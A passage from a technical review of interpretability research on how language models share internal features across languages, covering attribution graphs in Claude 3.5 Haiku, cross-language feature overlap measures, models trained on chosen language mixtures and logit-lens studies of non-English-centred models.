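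A limited set of attention heads performed the step from "small" to "large". "Opposite" features at the attending position and "adjective" features at the attended position both contributed to these heads' attention scores. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to give the French word for "large" and began to predict "petit" ("small") and similar words, such as "peu" ("little") and "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

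This explains most of what was missing for French, and it is consistent with the idea that the antonym features help activate heads that reverse meanings. But the method does not automatically explain why a head doesn't attend to the other positions, which is also part of what determines its attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues describe only the French case, so other heads may perform this step in English or Chinese, even though the features before and after it are shared.

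It is also unclear how well the synonym edit tested this step. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns at their original values in their own perturbation experiments. If the synonym edit did the same, the synonym features could not have redirected attention and must have changed the answer in some other way. The suppression experiment on the French prompt is therefore better evidence about how "small" becomes "large".

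### English as the default

The "large" features are shared across languages, but they often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on the corresponding words in other languages. Answers in French or Chinese depend more on extra features, each of which promotes a word in a particular language.

The features that detect an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features that promote "large" in English. They mainly suppress other features that would favour a different language. One of these English-quote features has its strongest negative link to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, most of all English. Lindsey and colleagues call this double inhibition, because the English-quote feature makes English words more likely by suppressing a feature that suppresses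 them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the shared "large" features give "big" a score of 4 and "grand" a score of 2. A feature $R$, for "large" in a Romance language, subtracts 3 from the score for "big" and adds 3 to the score for "grand" when fully active. The activation of $R$ is 0.3 without any language cue, 1 with a French quotation mark, and 0 with an English one.

| Quotation mark | Activation of $R$ | Score of "big" | Score of "grand" | More probable word |
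|---|---|---|---|---|
| no language cue | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 | "big" (55%) |
| English | 0 | 4 | 2 | "big" (88%) |
| French | 1 | 1 | 5 | "grand" (98%) |

The English quotation mark has no direct link to "big", but it raises the word's score by 0.9 by lowering $R$ by 0.3. Each unit of $R$ lowers the score by 3 points, so the effect is $(-0.3) \times (-3) = 0.9$. English is the default in this example because "big" has the highest score even when nothing indicates the language. Unlike the French word, which depends on a feature that promotes it, "big" depends mainly on its competitors being weak.

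Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses multilingual features, especially in the middle layers, and that English is the default output. This conclusion is close to Wendler and colleagues' view of Llama-2, and it suggests how a logit lens could show English words for a French prompt, since the shared "large" features may become active before the French ones.

A complete pivot would also make English the default, since every answer would exist in English first. The direct links help a little to distinguish the two accounts, because the "large" features seem to promote words in several languages and favour English only somewhat, whereas a feature for an English word should promote just that word, with a later step translating it. However, the evidence that English is the default comes from the links in the graphs, and none of the three edits tests it directly. A direct test would be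 to suppress the French language features without adding those of another language, and check whether the answer becomes English.

The default may simply reflect how much of the model's training data was in English. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have a default language.

### How far to trust the graphs

These graphs describe a stand-in for Haiku, in which a transcoder with 30 million features replaces the model's MLPs. The transcoder used an average of 235 active features per token and reproduced the MLPs' outputs with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. For each prompt, the researchers add the difference back as a fixed correction, so the stand-in gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but it could reach that output by different steps.

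Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely the steps match by disturbing a small 18-layer research model and its stand-in in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew from layer to layer. A graph is therefore more reliable about a feature's effects in the next few layers than about a long chain from the first layers to the answer. The antonym circuit is such a chain, so the evidence for its overall outline depends heavily on the edits.

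Some effects of an edit would appear even if the graph were wrong. The technique holds the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, and within that range the direct effects of one feature on another agree with the graph by construction. So if editing a feature weakens its immediate neighbour, that is only weak evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's final output. The edits produced correct synonyms and opposites in three languages, which would be hard to get by accident.

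The edits also had to be unusually strong. As with any steering, this risks effects the features never have in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the strength is needed because their edits reach only part of each mechanism. For example, if the chosen synonym features carried a quarter of the model's full synonym signal, multiplying them by four would make up for the rest. They also typically try an edit at several layers and report the layer where it works best, which makes the results look stronger than an arbitrary choice of layer would.

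Double inhibition is especially easy to miss because it works by keeping features inactive, and a graph normally includes only active ones. On an English prompt, the feature for "large" in Romance languages may be missing from the graph because the English-quote features have suppressed it. Researchers can add inactive features, but they first need an idea of which ones matter. The graphs may therefore show only some of the ways Haiku favours English.

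The antonym prompts belong to the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well, and Lindsey and colleagues describe such cases as existence proofs. They report that shared features consistently performed the central part of the computation in the other multilingual examples they examined, but those were also simple prompts that the method could handle. A graph can fail for reasons unrelated to language, such as a step that runs through attention, so the failures are not evidence that the model processes languages separately. Still, finding the opposite of a common adjective is about as easy as a multilingual task can be. The result shows that Haiku can answer a question through shared features, but not how often it does so in a long conversation or on a difficult problem.

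Larger samples would require a lot of work because, according to Anthropic, understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's parameters. They can apply the method to popular open models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which draws attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Harrasse and colleagues used the same kind of transcoder on small models they had trained, and found a shared space even in one trained without English.

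## Counting shared features as models grow

Anthropic claims that larger models share more across languages. Testing this requires counting all the features a model uses on ordinary text, not only those in the antonym circuit.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Anthropic first described multilingual features in one of its production models in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check its reliability, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six languages, this feature had a higher average activation than any other in the dictionary.

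The paper reports that many other features respond to the same concept in several languages, but it gives no count. The researchers meant the Wikipedia test as a basic check on one feature, which responds to a famous bridge. They also studied only one model, so their results can't show whether sharing depends on model size.

### Intersection over union

Lindsey and colleagues made the count in 2025. They collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they recorded every transcoder feature that was active anywhere in the paragraph. If $A$ is the set of features active on the English version and $B$ the set active on the Chinese one, the overlap is their Jaccard index, the intersection divided by the union:

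$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The researchers calculated this ratio for every layer and every pair of languages. Two unrelated paragraphs can share features, for instance because both contain commas. As a baseline, the researchers also calculated the ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Suppose that in one layer, an English paragraph about volcanoes activates ten features. Its Chinese translation also activates ten, and so does a Chinese paragraph about tax law. The following counts are invented:

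| Model | Chinese paragraph | Features in both | Features in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | translation | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Smaller | tax law | 2 | 18 | 11% |
| Larger | translation | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Larger | tax law | 2 | 18 | 11% |

The larger model shares more in this example, but how much more depends on how sharing is measured. The fraction of each paragraph's features that also appear in its translation rises from 40 to 60 per cent, a factor of 1.5. The overlap rises by a factor of 1.7. The gap between the overlap and the baseline grows from 14 to 32 points, a factor of 2.3.

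According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages that a smaller model does. Anthropic doesn't specify in its summary which of these calculations it used, or for which layers. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, as both the pivot hypothesis and the shared-concept hypothesis predict.

Haiku's advantage was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. English and French share many spellings, so a model can activate the same features on both without representing much of the meaning of either. Features active on both English and Chinese text are more likely to depend on meaning, which makes the large advantage on the Chinese pairs the most persuasive part of the result.

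### Longer paragraphs share more

Jermyn and Gurnee, two researchers at Anthropic, later revisited the measurement and found that overlap increases with the length of the text. They suggest that the model may need some context before it builds a representation of what a passage means. Another possibility they raise is that the ratio may mostly reflect activations that have little to do with meaning, such as features for position in the text and features that are weakly active by mistake.

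The second explanation could have a large effect, because a feature counts if it is active on a single token. Take a set of features that are each active at random on 1 per cent of tokens. The probability $p$ that such a feature is active somewhere in a 20-token text is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 per cent. It is active in both of two texts with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so the expected overlap is roughly

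$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p} \approx 10\%.$$

For 100-token texts, $p$ is 63 per cent and the overlap is 46 per cent, even though these features carry no meaning.

Random activations raise the baseline overlap between unrelated paragraphs as much as the overlap between translations, but information about the topic that accumulates over the text should raise only the latter. It is therefore safer to compare models by how far the overlap between translations exceeds the baseline, particularly when one model's dictionary is noisier than the other's.

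### Why might Haiku share more?

Lindsey and colleagues compare only two models. The larger one shares more features across languages by their measure, but two models can't establish a trend, and the comparison doesn't show that size is the cause. The baseline is the only control they describe, and the models may also differ in their dictionaries, training data and proficiency in Chinese.

Dictionary size can affect the count even when the model stays the same. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of the same model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. If a larger dictionary splits a shared feature by language, the measured overlap falls.

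A small dictionary can have the opposite effect and make languages look more alike than they are. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more than 50 per cent likely to have a feature for a concept once the concept appears about once in every $N$ tokens of the training text, where $N$ is the number of features that are ever active. For their largest dictionary, $N$ was about 12 million. Suppose a concept appears once in a million tokens, and 1 per cent of those mentions are in Chinese. That dictionary will probably have a feature for the concept. But the Chinese mentions appear only once in 100 million tokens, so it will probably not have a separate feature for them, even if the model represents them separately.

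Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, but nobody knows how fine a dictionary that is relative to everything the model represents, and the comparison between models depends on this. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Researchers could test whether dictionary size explains the gap between models by repeating the count with several dictionary sizes for each model.

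The overlap between languages also depends on the mix of training text. Harrasse and colleagues trained models on different mixtures and found that the overlap between the features of English and those of other languages rose from about 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English went from 20 to 90 per cent.

The best rival explanation is probably that the larger model knows the languages better. If the smaller model understands Chinese poorly, a Chinese paragraph about volcanoes won't activate its features for volcanoes, even if those features work well in English. That would also explain why the gain was larger for the pairs with Chinese. Size would then matter only because larger models learn their weaker languages better, and a small model with much more Chinese training might do as well as Haiku. One way to check would be to count shared features only on paragraphs that both models can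 translate correctly.

### Comparisons between open models

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares two models from the same family, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It identifies the features most associated with toxic text in each language, then calculates the Jaccard index of these sets for each pair of languages. Overlap was highest in the middle layers of both models, and it was somewhat stronger and more stable in the larger one. Anthropic's result points in the same direction, but the difference here seems much smaller than a doubling, and the comparison covers only features for toxic text.

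*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives less support for an effect of model size. It measured the fraction of features shared across languages in five open models. Two Qwen models of different sizes had closely matching profiles, while a Gemma model shared about 90 per cent of its features. Model family seems to have mattered more than size in this small sample. In the Qwen models, the shared fraction also kept rising with depth, whereas Anthropic found a peak in the middle layers.

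The percentages in different papers can't be combined into one curve, because each paper defines sharing differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 503 language-shared features among 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.025 per cent. Model size is very unlikely to explain the gap between that figure and Gemma's 90 per cent. The 503 features were selected by a strict rule, and the 2 million cover the dictionaries of all layers.

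*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), an older study, found that languages shared fewer neurons in larger models, the opposite of Anthropic's result. It looked for the neurons that encode grammatical properties in 43 languages in mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R. Languages with a larger share of the training data overlapped more with others. Part of the decrease in larger models could be due to chance, because two random sets of 50 neurons have on average 3.3 in common in a layer of 768, the width of the smaller XLM-R, but 2.4 in a layer of 1,024, the width of the larger one. Encoders like these may also behave differently from today's models, and neurons differ from features.

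The 2022 result does fit a common explanation of why languages share representations at all. According to *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), a model with limited capacity has no room for a separate representation in each language, so it has to find efficient ones that serve several. Taken alone, this explanation predicts that a larger model should share less, since it has more room. To reconcile it with Anthropic's finding, one would have to assume that larger models also store much more, so that space stays scarce, or that a model must know two languages well before it can merge them.

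### Sharing during training

Comparing one model with itself at different stages of training avoids several of these problems. The architecture and number of parameters stay fixed, and a suitable method can also keep the dictionary fixed. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared checkpoints of BLOOM-1B at 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens. It used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints together, so feature 12,525 is the same feature at each checkpoint.

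They then looked for the features that matter for making verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". For each feature, the researchers estimated the effect of setting it to zero on

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong word}) - \log p(\text{correct word}).$$

If the model gives "are" a probability of 80 per cent and "is" 10 per cent, $m$ is $\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about −2.1. If removing a feature changes these to 50 and 25 per cent, $m$ rises to about −0.7, so the feature has an effect of about 1.4. The researchers ranked the features by this effect in each language and counted how many of the top ten each pair of languages shared.

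At 6 billion tokens, the overlap was moderate. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, it dipped slightly at 55 billion, then rose well above its initial level by 341 billion. Accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints, so the features kept converging after the model had learned the task. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features throughout, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

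This suggests that longer training alone can increase sharing. If Haiku trained on more text than the smaller model, that could explain part of the gap. The counts are small, though, so one more shared feature raises a top-ten overlap by ten percentage points. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each feature.

The individual features also don't all fit a steady move from separate to shared. A feature for the main verb of English sentences had 78 per cent of its total effect at the first checkpoint and 7 per cent at the last, but a feature for relative pronouns in five languages, including Arabic, was about equally important at all three checkpoints. Körner and colleagues likewise found usable shared concepts early in training in their patching experiments on EuroLLM. Some sharing therefore seems to be there almost from the start, and further training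 adds to it.

### Similar hidden states and transfer

Researchers who say that larger models are "more aligned" across languages may mean that the models have more shared features, that their hidden states for translations are more similar, or that what they learn in one language shows up more reliably in another. All three can increase together, but an increase in one doesn't imply an increase in the others.

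*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) shows that two languages' representations can be similar without sharing features. It compared models that were each trained on a single language and so had no parameters in common. Its measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of distances between sentences and ignores the vectors' coordinates. If an English model and a French model both place sentences about rain and snow close together and far from one about taxes, they score high even if their vectors look nothing alike. Separately trained models scored above a baseline of shuffled sentences, which stayed near zero, and the gap widened as the training text grew, up to 1,000 megabytes. So when the states of two languages grow more similar in larger or better-trained models, each language's representation may simply have improved without the model merging them.

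Transfer in behaviour does generally improve with size. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models carried knowledge from one language to another better in every family it tested, though the gains became smaller as the models grew. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) gives these results for Gemma 3 on maths problems in several languages, where the gap measures how far performance drops outside the source language:

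| Model | Accuracy in target languages | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.9% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.1% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 4.1% |

Some narrowing of the gap is unavoidable as models become more accurate, so not all of it is evidence of growing transfer. A model with 93.3 per cent accuracy in the target languages can have a gap of at most 6.7 per cent, even if it is perfect in the source language. Very weak models can also have small gaps. Gemma 4 E2B solved only 13 per cent of the problems in the target languages, yet its gap was 5 per cent, well below that of Gemma 3 4B.

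Anthropic suggests that shared features would let Claude learn something in one language and use it in another. This is plausible, but the paragraph count measured only which features were active. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B could translate romanized text into English, although its representations overlapped comparatively little with those of the same text in its native script. Models can also fail at a task despite shared representations. When Llama-2 failed to translate words into Estonian, its middle layers still favoured the right English word.

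## Models trained on chosen language mixtures

Llama-2, Aya-23 and Claude differ in size, tokenizer and training text, so comparing them can't show whether a shared space needs a dominant language. A cleaner test is to train models that differ only in their mix of languages. Harrasse and colleagues did this with English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

### Nine small models

The team trained models of two sizes. The larger models follow the design of GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. About 92 million of those parameters are the vectors for the 119,547 tokens in the vocabulary, and the other 86 million or so are in the layers. These models learned from 3.55 billion tokens of web text. The smaller models have 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that the team had translated into all five languages.

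At each size, the researchers trained four models, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the text and the other four languages sharing the rest equally. When English made up 90 per cent, each of the others made up 2.5 per cent, or about 89 million tokens for the larger model. The researchers also trained a ninth model, of the larger size, on equal parts of the other four languages and no English. They used equal amounts of all five languages to train the tokenizer and the cross-layer transcoders with which they looked inside the models. Otherwise English might have taken up most of the vocabulary and features.

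### An entropy score for features

To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues took text sequences of 16 tokens and counted those in which the feature was active at least once. Let $A_l(f)$ be this count for feature $f$ in language $l$. Then

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\log p_l(f).$$

The sum is the entropy of the feature's activity over the languages. Dividing by $\log 5$, the largest value it can have for five languages, puts the score between 0 and 1. The team's main results use the 100 sequences on which each feature is most active. Here are three features with invented counts:

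| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Winter" in any language | 24 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 0.99 |
| Arabic text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 1 | 0.14 |
| A word ending in French and German | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

For the Arabic feature, the Arabic term is $0.96 \times \ln(1/0.96) \approx 0.039$ and each of the other four is $0.01 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.046$. The five terms add up to 0.223, and dividing by $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$ gives 0.14.

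The score depends only on where a feature is active. A feature for commas would also score close to 1, so a high score doesn't prove that languages share meanings.

A layer's score is the average of its features' scores, weighted by how often each feature is active. Suppose a layer had only the "winter" feature, active on 2 per cent of tokens, and the Arabic feature, active on 18 per cent. The plain average of their scores is 0.57, but the weighted average is 0.22. A few frequently active language features can therefore give a layer a low score even if it has many shared features.

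### The rise and fall across layers

In the 12-layer models, the score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The curve had this shape in every mixture from 20 to 90 per cent English, and also in the model trained without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6.

This is strong evidence that shared features don't require an English pivot. The ninth model had learned no English beyond whatever stray text its web data contained, so it could hardly have translated everything into English. None of its four languages made up more than a quarter of the training text, so there was no obvious replacement for English either.

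Attribution graphs suggested what the shared features do. When a model had to complete "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" or its translations, groups of middle-layer features were used for all five languages. When the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece", the features were mostly specific to one language. Schut and colleagues had found a similar difference between content words and grammatical words with the logit lens, but they had looked only for English equivalents, a limitation the graphs don't have.

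In the 4-layer models, scores were similar across all layers instead of rising and falling. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern needs a model of some minimum size. These models could still share features between languages. With only four layers, the same layer may have to recognise words, work with their meanings and prepare the output, so every layer would contain both shared and language-specific features. The small models also learned from different text, so it is impossible to tell whether depth, size or data flattened the curve.

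The transcoder had only 24,576 features per layer for five languages, so it may have merged concepts that the model represents separately. This would make the middle layers look more multilingual than they are. The researchers saw a version of this problem in the first layer, where features for single tokens also fired on unrelated tokens in other languages. They based their curves on the top 100 sequences partly to reduce it.

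### Features that set the output language

Near the output, each language has a few features that are active on 50 to 100 per cent of its tokens. The tokens on which they are inactive are mostly at the start of a sequence, where the text could still be French, English or German. Their activity is a roughly linear function of the token vectors and of features in the early layers. The model seems to detect the language of the text in its early layers and use that information again near the output, while the layers in between work mainly with features shared across languages.

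To test this, Harrasse and colleagues set the late features of one language to zero and added those of another, at the strength they had on a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to get it to first place, they usually had to change further features or search for a better strength. So these features strongly influence the output language but don't determine it alone. Lindsey and colleagues instead changed the language in Claude 3.5 Haiku by editing the first few layers. The two results are compatible if early features detect the language and late ones act on it.

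Dominant languages had fewer of these frequent features than other languages did. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that Haiku produces English by default and needs an additional signal to produce other languages.

The researchers also counted how many of each language's frequent features belong to English as well. This overlap rose from about 77 to 84 per cent as the share of English increased. The other languages overlapped more with one another, averaging 89 per cent in the mixture with 20 per cent English, but this difference nearly disappeared in mixtures with more English. The researchers interpret this as the other languages converging on English when English dominates.

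These percentages don't follow from the definition the paper gives. A feature counts as French if it is active on at least 3 per cent of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. It could count as English too only if those sequences were split exactly evenly between French and English, so the overlap should be close to zero. The team presumably used a looser rule. It is also odd that, in the 90 per cent mixture, Chinese and Arabic overlapped by 86.6 per cent, while French and German, which are related and share an alphabet, overlapped by only 78.1 per cent. The increase with the share of English may be real, but the figures are not a reliable measure of how much the languages have in common.

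### Why English still does better

The models did better in English than in the other languages, even when trained on equal parts of all five languages. Shared middle layers are evidently not enough for equal performance.

One cause is that a prompt in some languages may fail to activate a shared circuit. For the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is", the models had a group of features for the pair of men and women, and a competing tendency to copy the word "men". In the model trained on 90 per cent English, these features were missing from the Arabic graph. They were present in the model trained on 50 per cent English, which had five times as much Arabic training text. When the researchers added the missing features to the Arabic run, the model gave the right answer. This is only moderate support for their account of the failure, because they had searched for an intervention strength that worked,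 and because features for men and women may promote the word "women" directly.

Harrasse and colleagues also trained copies of a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German alone and compared the features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features became stronger and did more to promote words in the language of the extra training. The researchers infer that weak late features had limited the model's performance in these languages. The changes are weak support for this, because training on Arabic alone rewards a model for always writing Arabic, which would probably strengthen the late Arabic features even if they had not been too weak before.

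The evidence on tokenization is more direct. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53. By the team's count, 89 per cent of the Arabic tokens were meaningless fragments, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones. For example, *al-radar* ("the radar") was split into *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, whereas "reading" was split into "read" and "ing". The model had to reassemble Arabic words in its first layers, up to about layer 3, before it could use their meaning. Languages whose words were split more finely had weaker links from their tokens to the features needed for the task (a correlation of −0.82). However, with so few languages, script or word structure could explain part of this correlation.

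Giving Arabic a larger part of the vocabulary would probably not help much. The team compared the tokenizer with single-language ones and found tokens-per-word ratios between 0.96 and 1.06, so Arabic already had a fair share. Building tokens from frequent character sequences seems to suit English words better, but Arabic still reached the same shared features in layers 5 and 6. The extra training on Arabic and German also made the early layers better at assembling words, but for Chinese it made them worse, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

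### Japanese-centred models

The entropy score shows that languages share features, but not which language's words the shared states resemble. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, applied the logit lens to much larger models built around Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. They used 166 words with translations. To score each word, they multiplied the probabilities of its successive tokens, which separates Japanese words from Chinese ones that begin with the same character.

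For each language, they compared a model that had started from an English-centred one with another that had learned from a more mixed diet from the beginning. These are the results for Japanese when a model had to name a word from its Japanese description:

| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow-13B | Llama-2's, then more text that was 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
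| LLM-jp-3-13B | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese | Japanese |

The other languages followed a similar pattern. Most of the models built on an English-centred model still relied mainly on English, while those trained on a mixture of languages from the start relied mainly on their own language. The French model Lucie sometimes favoured English words, probably because many are also French words. English was also weaker under the lens in Aya-23 and Apertus.

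The persistence of English in Swallow is less surprising given the model's full training history. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that Llama-2 was trained on 2,000 billion tokens and Swallow on an additional 100 billion. Over both stages, about 86 per cent of the text was English and only 4.4 per cent was Japanese. Given its small share of the total, the additional Japanese had a large effect on what the lens shows.

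When LLM-jp translated French *préparation* into Chinese, the lens showed the Japanese word 準備 before the Chinese 准备, although the prompt contained no Japanese. This is more informative than the description task, because a model that processed each language separately could also show Japanese throughout a Japanese prompt. In general, the middle layers first favoured whichever of English and Japanese was closer to the source language, then whichever was closer to the target. On the *préparation* prompt, Llama-2 showed the beginning of the English word "preparation", and Swallow showed both the English and the Japanese.

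The language detected with the lens depends strongly on the training mixture, but the small models formed shared features in every mixture. The simplest explanation for both results is that a language's dominance in the mixture affects which words the shared states resemble, but not whether the states are shared. However, the unembedding also learns from the mixture, so the lens alone can't show how much the mixture changes the hidden states themselves.

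In an earlier version of the study, the researchers averaged the difference between Swallow's hidden states at layers 26 and 40 over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average vector at layer 26 changed the leading tokens from English words to their Japanese equivalents. If one vector works for many different words, it can't contain their individual translations. The states must already hold the meaning in a form that fits both the English and Japanese words, so changing the language doesn't require translating each word.

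The training mixture also seems to affect content. Zhong and colleagues asked 49 questions about "our country", for which the right answer depends on who is asking. When they asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it answered "English", in Japanese. On average, Llama-2 favoured the American answers from its middle layers until near the last layer, while Swallow and LLM-jp favoured the Japanese ones much earlier. A lens that prefers English words wouldn't explain this by itself, because a Japanese answer decoded as English would still be about Japan. But the result doesn't prove that Llama-2 reasons in English. Its training data contained far more about the United States, so it could have made the same mistake with a representation that belongs to no language.

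### Is sharing built into the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues attribute the shared space to the architecture, not to language dominance. Their ninth model supports the claim that dominance is not the cause. The claim about architecture goes much further, since it implies that a network of this design should develop shared representations from almost any multilingual text. All nine models used the same general design, the same five languages and the same kind of tokenizer, so the study does little to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the data.

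Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, found a case in which the same kind of network did not share representations between languages. They trained GPT-2-style models with 85 million parameters in their layers, almost exactly the size of the 12-layer models. Both languages were English, with the same grammar and meanings, but the second used a duplicate vocabulary that had no tokens in common with the first. In models trained on equal amounts of both, the vectors for a word and its duplicate had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02. With a 90/10 split, the average rose to 0.28.

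The models' performance followed the same pattern. The researchers calculated how many tokens a single-language model would need to do equally well, then divided this by the number the bilingual model had seen in that language. A ratio above 1 means the other language helped. With equal amounts of each language, the ratio was 0.89, so the duplicate hurt performance. With the 90/10 split, it was 2.08 for the rarer language.

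Although this seems to show that a dominant language is necessary, the effect did not carry over to real languages. When Schäfer and colleagues used English and French, an uneven split still helped the rarer language, but it did not make the hidden states of translated sentences more alike than an equal split did. Dominance also mattered less with more languages. Ten duplicates in equal amounts reached a value of about 1.7, possibly because the model had too little capacity to store each separately. The five languages that Harrasse and colleagues used in a model of similar size may have created some of the same pressure.

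Shared tokens are another likely condition for shared representations. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, trained models on an artificial multilingual task based on the board game Othello. Ordinary training on several artificial languages did not produce a shared representation, but adding tokens that were identical across languages helped. Real languages have such tokens even when their scripts differ. For example, Arabic and Chinese web pages contain digits, punctuation and names in Latin letters. Schäfer and colleagues also got better results for English and French when they merged the tokens the two languages had in common.

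Translated text, by contrast, seems largely unnecessary. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Finnish. The share of translated sentence pairs ranged from zero to 5 per cent. English and Finnish overlapped to about the same degree in the middle layers of all four models. The training data for the model without pairs still included some text from the translation collections, but not side by side with its translation.

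Leino and Tiedemann also applied their measures to an untrained model to test directly what the architecture contributes. Its hidden states for translated sentences were already more similar than those for random pairs, perhaps because translations share names. But a measure that allows for linear differences between the two languages scored the trained models much higher, at about 0.7 in the middle layers. The architecture makes sharing possible, but a model acquires most of it through training. The four trained models extend the finding to a larger size and a distant language pair, but English is dominant in all of them, so they can't be used to test whether dominance matters.

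The mixture can affect a shared space even where it doesn't determine whether one forms. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters each, either on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They rotated the English representations of two models to match as closely as possible on 3,000 common words, then compared 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" lies closer to "red" or to "white". In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than English-only models with different random starting values differed from one another. The gap was largest in the middle layers, where the concept space is thought to be.

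The team could not match both the length of training and the amount of English. If both models saw the same amount of English, the bilingual one trained for twice as long, and if they trained equally long, it saw half as much English. The difference appeared under both conditions, so neither imbalance alone explains it. The models had seen at most about 100 million tokens, and larger models might learn more similar concepts. At this scale, learning Chinese or Persian changes what a model associates with an English word, so its concepts can be shared between languages without being neutral.

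## Grammar, script and language identity: what is shared and what is not

Most of the experiments so far dealt with word meanings. A sentence also has a grammar, a script and a language. A model could use the same representation of "book" in Hindi and English but separate mechanisms for plurals, letters or both.

### Number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical concepts in layer 16 of two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used annotated sentences in the 23 languages that Aya was built for. For each concept and language they trained a probe, a simple classifier that adds up the hidden states of a sentence and predicts, for example, whether the sentence contains a plural. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. Because the probe is linear, its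 score splits into one contribution per feature:

$$s = c + \sum_i F_i\,(w \cdot v_i) + \text{error}.$$

Here $F_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ summed over the sentence, $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $w$ holds the probe's weights and $c$ is a constant. The researchers ranked the features by their effect on the probe and kept the top 32 for each concept in each language. The overlap between languages reached 50 per cent for some concepts, or about 21 shared features between two sets of 32. It was higher for concepts that many languages mark, such as number. Llama and Aya gave largely the same results, although over 90 per cent of Llama's training text was English.

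One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. This is hard to explain if the model pivots entirely through English, because English marks gender only on a few pronouns and a translation into English would lose most of it. The feature might respond only to male and female people, which English does express, but such a feature would be of limited use to a probe because much grammatical gender has nothing to do with people (the sun is feminine in German and masculine in French).

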